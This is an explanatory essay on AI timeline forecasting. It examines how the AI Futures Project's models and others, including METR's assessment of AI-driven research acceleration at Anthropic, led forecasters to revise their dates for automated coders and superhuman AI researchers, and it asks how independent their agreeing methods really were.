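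The panel's low forecasts are still some reason to suspect that its median date for AGI, 2050, is too late. If AI progresses twice as fast as the panellists assume, the wait would be 12 years instead of 24. But this correction works only if AGI is being held back by the abilities that benchmarks measure. LEAP defines AGI by economically useful work, including the parts that are hard to turn into a test. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the IMO in July 2026, but a month later Cotra knew of no documented case of one organising a child's birthday party.

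## Models of AI timelines: three methods agreed, then the forecast moved

A timeline model uses equations to calculate a date for human-level AI from measurements such as benchmark scores. The modeller supplies estimates of how capable AI is now, how fast it is improving and how capable it has to become.

None of the dates predicted by the main models has arrived yet, so nobody can score the predictions against what happened. But one group, the AI Futures Project, has published its models, their settings and several revisions since April 2025. Its methods have agreed closely twice in that time, and both times the group later moved its forecast by at least a year.

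### From brains to benchmarks

Early models were based on comparisons with the human brain. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computing power with the number of operations the brain performs per second. From this comparison, he predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report instead estimated how much computation it would take to *train* a system like the brain. She also estimated how much algorithmic progress would help, and combined computation and algorithmic efficiency into one measure, *effective compute*. A developer with 10 units of computation and algorithms three times as efficient as today's has 30 units of effective compute. Her median date was 2050.

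Tom Davidson later added a feedback loop, in which AI that can do part of AI research speeds up the rest. With his original settings, the model gave 2040. Computation and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with newer data the same equations give the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier.

### The two models behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a leading company automates programming and then AI research during 2027. The group used two models to estimate the arrival date of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could replace the company's best programmers.

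The time-horizon model extrapolated METR's time horizons to the length a superhuman coder would need. The benchmark model estimated when AI would master RE-Bench, then added time for everything the test leaves out, such as very large programs. Both models assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. With median settings, their dates for the superhuman coder were within about a year of each other, in 2027 or 2028.

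In June 2025 a blogger known as titotal published a long critique of both models. One of its main objections was to the assumption, used in many of the simulations, that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5, and the time horizon doubles infinitely many times within 5 / 0.1 = 50 months.

On such a curve, AI's starting ability hardly affects the forecast. If a superhuman coder is 12 doublings away, it arrives in about 36 months. If today's AI were a million times worse, the superhuman coder would be 32 doublings away but would still arrive in 48 months. With steady five-month doublings, the extra 20 doublings would add more than eight years. titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past measurements badly.

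Eli Lifland, who had worked on the models, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the time-horizon model, but he defended the idea that growth would speed up. The group argues that some future AI will outperform people at tasks of any length, so the measured horizon must eventually go to infinity. That is a reasonable argument for some curve that bends upward, but it doesn't justify choosing 10%.

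Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder had been 2030, later than the December 2028 his model gave, because he expected the model to contain mistakes he didn't know about.

### Years later, then eighteen months earlier

In December 2025 the group published a new model that put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old ones had. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, most of the change came from how the group modelled AI speeding up AI research before fully automating it. The group now expected smaller early speed-ups, and this changed its views more than any new data did. Both April models had included these speed-ups, so their agreement could not have revealed a mistake about them.

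The new model has three milestones that matter here:

- An *Automated Coder* (AC) is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) can also take over the rest of AI research. For this it needs *research taste*, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.
- A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual work.

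The model simulates the path to these milestones many times, drawing its settings from ranges that each forecaster chooses. The group says that only some settings are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

Three months later the forecasts moved back toward earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons, including new METR measurements and the growing popularity of coding agents. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80%-success time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years of work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

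| Forecast published | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median for AC |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Both forecasters revised their dates much less in August than in April, so by then their forecasts appeared to be settling.

### August 2026: three methods, nearly one date

The December model used time horizons to set how capable an AC must be. The group had become unhappy with this because nobody knows which time horizon is long enough, or whether any finite one is. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* therefore added two more methods. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to the level it might have when an AC arrives. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

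Kokotajlo's numbers for a simplified version of the uplift method were:

- AI makes engineers twice as fast today.
- The part of the uplift above 1 doubles every five months. (An uplift of 1 means no help, so this part measures what AI adds.)
- An AC corresponds to an uplift of 20.

The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 5 \times 4.25 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

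Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The full model gives a somewhat earlier date, partly because it lets progress speed up as AI automates more of the research.

The calculation is easy to follow, but its inputs are very uncertain. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound for today's uplift. That figure came from a METR study that METR itself thought was biased downward. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 had given an average of 4. The table changes one input at a time and keeps his values for the others.

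| Change | Months until AC | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The 3.5-month figure comes from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken at face value, that is a doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend. The two surveys are also hard to compare because the 1.25 was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4 was a geometric mean.

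Other estimates available by August did not narrow the range much. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic were sped up by a factor of about 1.6 in early 2026. In July METR's Thomas Kwa argued that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. He based this on the amount of code that Anthropic's staff were merging, which was eight times as much per day as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026) assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and notes that others at METR disagree with him.

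The revenue method has a similar problem. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that revenue at the leading companies grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualised 8 in early 2026. The forecasters mostly assumed a factor of 5 to 7. A further tenfold rise would take 17 months at a factor of 5 a year, and 12 months at Anthropic's long-run factor of 10.

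Time horizons depend heavily on the tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks. The post's author had expected a factor of 4. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 20 equals about 17 months of progress.

The three methods gave nearly the same date, although inputs this loose could easily have put them years apart. The agreement surprised the group and made Kokotajlo slightly more confident in the model's forecast. He put his own median a month earlier than the model's.

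### How independent were the methods?

Kokotajlo called the three answers independent because he had guessed the settings for each method before anyone calculated the results. This is a real precaution, somewhat like physicists' blind analysis. But he already had a view about when an AC would arrive, and he presumably knew roughly which settings would produce that date. The AI Futures Project acknowledges in a footnote that its forecasters may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". They tried not to look at results while choosing settings, though Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift calculation before he set his own uplift numbers.

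The methods are also inputs to a single model. Each one helps to determine how capable an AC must be, and the rest of the model determines how soon AI will reach that level. The website measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. In August the leading AI scored 161, and the group assumed that the top score was rising by 15 points a year.

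Suppose the three methods put an AC at 181, 182 and 183 points. At 15 points a year, AI gets there in 16 to 18 months. If progress speeds up to 29 points a year, it takes 8 to 9 months. All three dates move about eight months earlier and end up even closer together. Agreement among the methods therefore could not show whether the assumed pace was right.

Some of the data also came from the same company, Anthropic. Kokotajlo's uplift estimate relied on its surveys, its revenue was the fastest-growing, and one of its models had helped shorten the time-horizon forecast in April. An unusually good year at Anthropic would have pushed all three methods toward earlier dates.

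If the methods' errors had a correlation of 0.8, as they did for the models that became alike in the ten-model example, the three methods would provide only about as much information as 1.15 independent ones. Nobody has measured the real correlation. The agreement probably ruled out some gross mistakes, such as an arithmetic error in one method, so "slightly more confident" was a defensible reaction.

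The agreement was also narrow, because changing the forecaster made much more difference than changing the method. Kokotajlo's median for an AC was November 2027. Lifland and Brendan Halstead used the same model with their own settings and adjustments, and their medians were January 2030 and January 2029, so the three medians spanned 26 months. Lifland was 90% confident of an AC by October 2070. The range is wider still if it includes experts outside the group, whose dates for broader forms of AI extend to mid-century and beyond.

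### Grading AI 2027

The August update also compared *AI 2027* with what had happened since its publication. This is a different sort of evidence from agreement between models, because the forecasters could make models agree by choosing the same settings for each, but their choices could not change what had happened.

They estimated that AI was progressing at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At a pace of 75%, something that takes 12 months in the scenario takes 16 in reality. In April the group had put the pace at about 65%. If progress continued at 75%, an AC would arrive in mid-2027, or in early 2028 at 60%. Kokotajlo pointed out that these dates were close to those from his three methods.

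The scenario's section on early 2026 was called "Coding Automation", which fits what happened. Its prediction that China's best models would be about six months behind was also close to the group's later estimate of about seven months. But the scenario expected China to merge its AI projects into one by mid-2026, which had not happened, and the leading American companies were less secure than the scenario's fictional one. The largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey the group had chosen to measure it.

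A group grading its own predictions can choose which measures to average, and that choice affects the score. The August version also dropped some older predictions. The score covers only the early part of the scenario, before AI does most of the research. Getting that part roughly right is good evidence about how fast AI was improving in 2025 and 2026, but weaker evidence about what happens once AI improves itself.

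One of the graded measures tracked that feedback directly: how much AI was speeding up software research. In August it was far behind the other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Anyone who relied on the average pace would have missed that the speedup driving the scenario's later chapters was furthest behind.

### METR's report on Anthropic

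Three months later, the group reversed its view of that feedback, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5.

METR's team spent 11 weeks on the study, as Lorica describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They examined test results for released and unreleased models, along with data on computation and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the yearly gain rose from about 15 points to about 29, according to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026). The central estimate of the speedup was a factor of 1.9, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

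METR found that faster growth in the computation used for training could not explain the change. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the AI-driven factor is

$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

which is also the figure that Lifland and colleagues took from the report.

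The figure is uncertain. Lorica notes that the overall factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. An overall factor of 1.4, with the same 80%, would give an AI-driven factor of only 1.3. Most of the tests have clear right answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower. Readers also can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

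In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Other forecasters were also surprised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

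If METR is right, the August forecast was wrong about the pace of progress at the time it was made. The acceleration had begun in late 2025, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by July. In August, the group's model still assumed a gain of 15 points a year, close to the pace METR estimated for the period before the acceleration. All three methods relied on this assumption. The mistake was understandable, since the two indexes are not identical and outsiders could not see the unreleased models.

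In its December 2025 revision, the group moved its dates several years later, largely because it now expected AI to speed up research less before full automation. Less than a year later, METR estimated a large speed-up of exactly that kind. The newer model may still be better built than the ones titotal criticised, but on this point the change seems to have made the forecast less accurate.

### New methods, much the same evidence

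Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published the forecasts in which they all expected an SAR in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of one before 2029. In August, Lifland's median for an AC had been January 2030. An SAR can't come before an AC, so his SAR forecast must have moved at least two years earlier. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that a TED-AI would arrive before 2028.

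It supported these forecasts with a new set of methods.

| Method | Date for an SAR | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The recent pace of progress, as METR estimated it |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 | Staff's own reports |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 | Anthropic's figures |
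| Extend the rise in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Staff's own reports, or the assumption that the whole speed-up came in the past 12 months |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | An assumption that AI can keep improving itself without more chips |
| Keep only simulations that match METR's estimate | Median of February 2027 | METR's estimate and the existing model |

Most of the dates fall in 2027, but their agreement is again a limited reason for confidence, because most entries in the table rely on METR's study of Anthropic or on Anthropic's own data. If Anthropic's progress was a temporary burst, or if METR misjudged AI's share of it, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

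Some of the methods were not even built separately. The research-taste method is a simplified version of the group's model, and the group used the filtered simulations to judge which settings for it were plausible. The filtered simulations also deserve some caution, because with Kokotajlo's settings fewer than 4% of simulations would pass the filter, and those would be the ones in which AI was already speeding up research unusually fast. Their median date was only three months after publication. Also requiring the simulations to match an acceleration of only 1.2 in May gave later dates.

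Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's automation data and said, in a remark quoted by Mowshowitz, that research at the company could be close to fully automated by the end of 2027, "lining up with other methods". One of the group's methods uses the same kind of data, so the agreement is unsurprising.

Agreement among people increased for the same reason. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several well-known commentators who changed their timelines after reading METR's report. Their forecasts moved in the same direction within two weeks, largely in reaction to that one document.

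### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed, as Cotra (2026) explains step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the study.

1. AI improves through better algorithms and through more computation for training. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.
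2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computation stays on trend, researchers' speed has to rise by the *square* of that factor, so by 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the necessary speed-up might be about 10.

Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, but she notes that Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12. Two quite different methods, calculating from the pace of progress and asking the people doing the work, gave similar answers.

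In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) doubts the agreement. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but then changed his mind. The staff's figure came from informal Slack polls answered with emoji, which METR itself treated as very loose evidence.

Tadepalli tests such figures by asking what else they would imply. He uses a model of Greenblatt's in which

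$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research computation}^{0.45}$$

In this model, making every researcher 7 times as fast is worth as much as multiplying the computation by $7^{0.55/0.45}$, or about 11. A company whose AI provided that speedup would rather lose 91% of its research computation than lose the AI. Tadepalli calculates that it would also rather fire 98% of its researchers than lose the AI. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both statements.

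When OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computation, or 40% of its staff, to keep the newest AI. This implies a speed-up of about 1.3, far below 7 or 12. However, the survey compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2, a capable model from late 2025, rather than with no AI, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. Tadepalli accepts that the true figure is higher than 1.3 but thinks it is still well below 7.

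### Other explanations for the acceleration

Cotra's calculation assumes that the computation used for experiments stayed on trend. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the main cause, but Tadepalli points out that it did not rule out faster growth in computation for experiments. If computation for experiments had reached twice its trend level, Greenblatt's model would predict 1.24 times the normal pace of progress with no extra help from AI. He thinks this is likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computers.

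In Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), a follow-up from late November, this adjustment reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. With a share of one half, the AI-driven factor would be at most about 1.45 instead of 1.7, still well above what Greenblatt had expected.

If Anthropic bought more computers *because* AI had made its researchers productive, AI still indirectly caused the extra progress. But the distinction between faster research and higher spending matters for a forecast, because AI that speeds up research can lead to better AI, which speeds up research further. A company can raise its spending on experiments above trend for a while, but it will eventually run short of money or chips.

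Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind, which has caught up in public benchmark results although its reported research automation looks closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. He argues that if AI-assisted research were the main driver of progress, the company doing the most of it should be widening its lead. He concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

His broadest objection concerns the step from an SAR to a TED-AI. The group's model treats AI that is better than experts at everything as a further result of AI research. People who expect human-level AI much later often dispute this, because they think progress in other kinds of work depends on data that developers can't easily collect. METR studied only AI research, mostly through tasks with checkable answers, so its report gives them little reason to change their minds. This objection weakens the case for a TED-AI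 soon after an SAR, but it doesn't affect the forecast of an SAR in 2027.

### The case for updating anyway

When Lifland and colleagues extended the recent pace in a straight line, with no further acceleration from automation, they got an SAR by the end of 2027. Several of their other simple methods also leave out further automation, and including it would bring the dates closer. If AI really has been improving about twice as fast as before, forecasts based on the old pace were too late, whatever caused the change, at least for as long as the new pace lasts.

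METR had also seen more than it could publish. Its team included people with no obvious interest in exaggerating Anthropic's progress, and they reported no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating over the next year. Mowshowitz was less surprised than most, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing similar progress for months. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

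How far a forecaster should move depends on how much they trusted the August model. Someone who trusted it completely would have given a 4% chance to an AI-driven factor of at least 1.7. If they thought METR's findings were ten times as likely with a factor that high as with a lower one, they should then raise their probability to about 29%. The group moved much further, which makes sense only if it also concluded that the model was wrong. It looked for the fault but could not reach strong conclusions about where it was.

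Mowshowitz thinks the group moved in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. Lifland and colleagues said they had published quickly because of the urgency and that their modelling might contain errors.

Another assessment like METR's could test the forecast before 2027 is over. If AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November, the part above 1 would have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, or 3.5 times. If that growth continued, the speedup factor would reach about 3.5 in May 2027.
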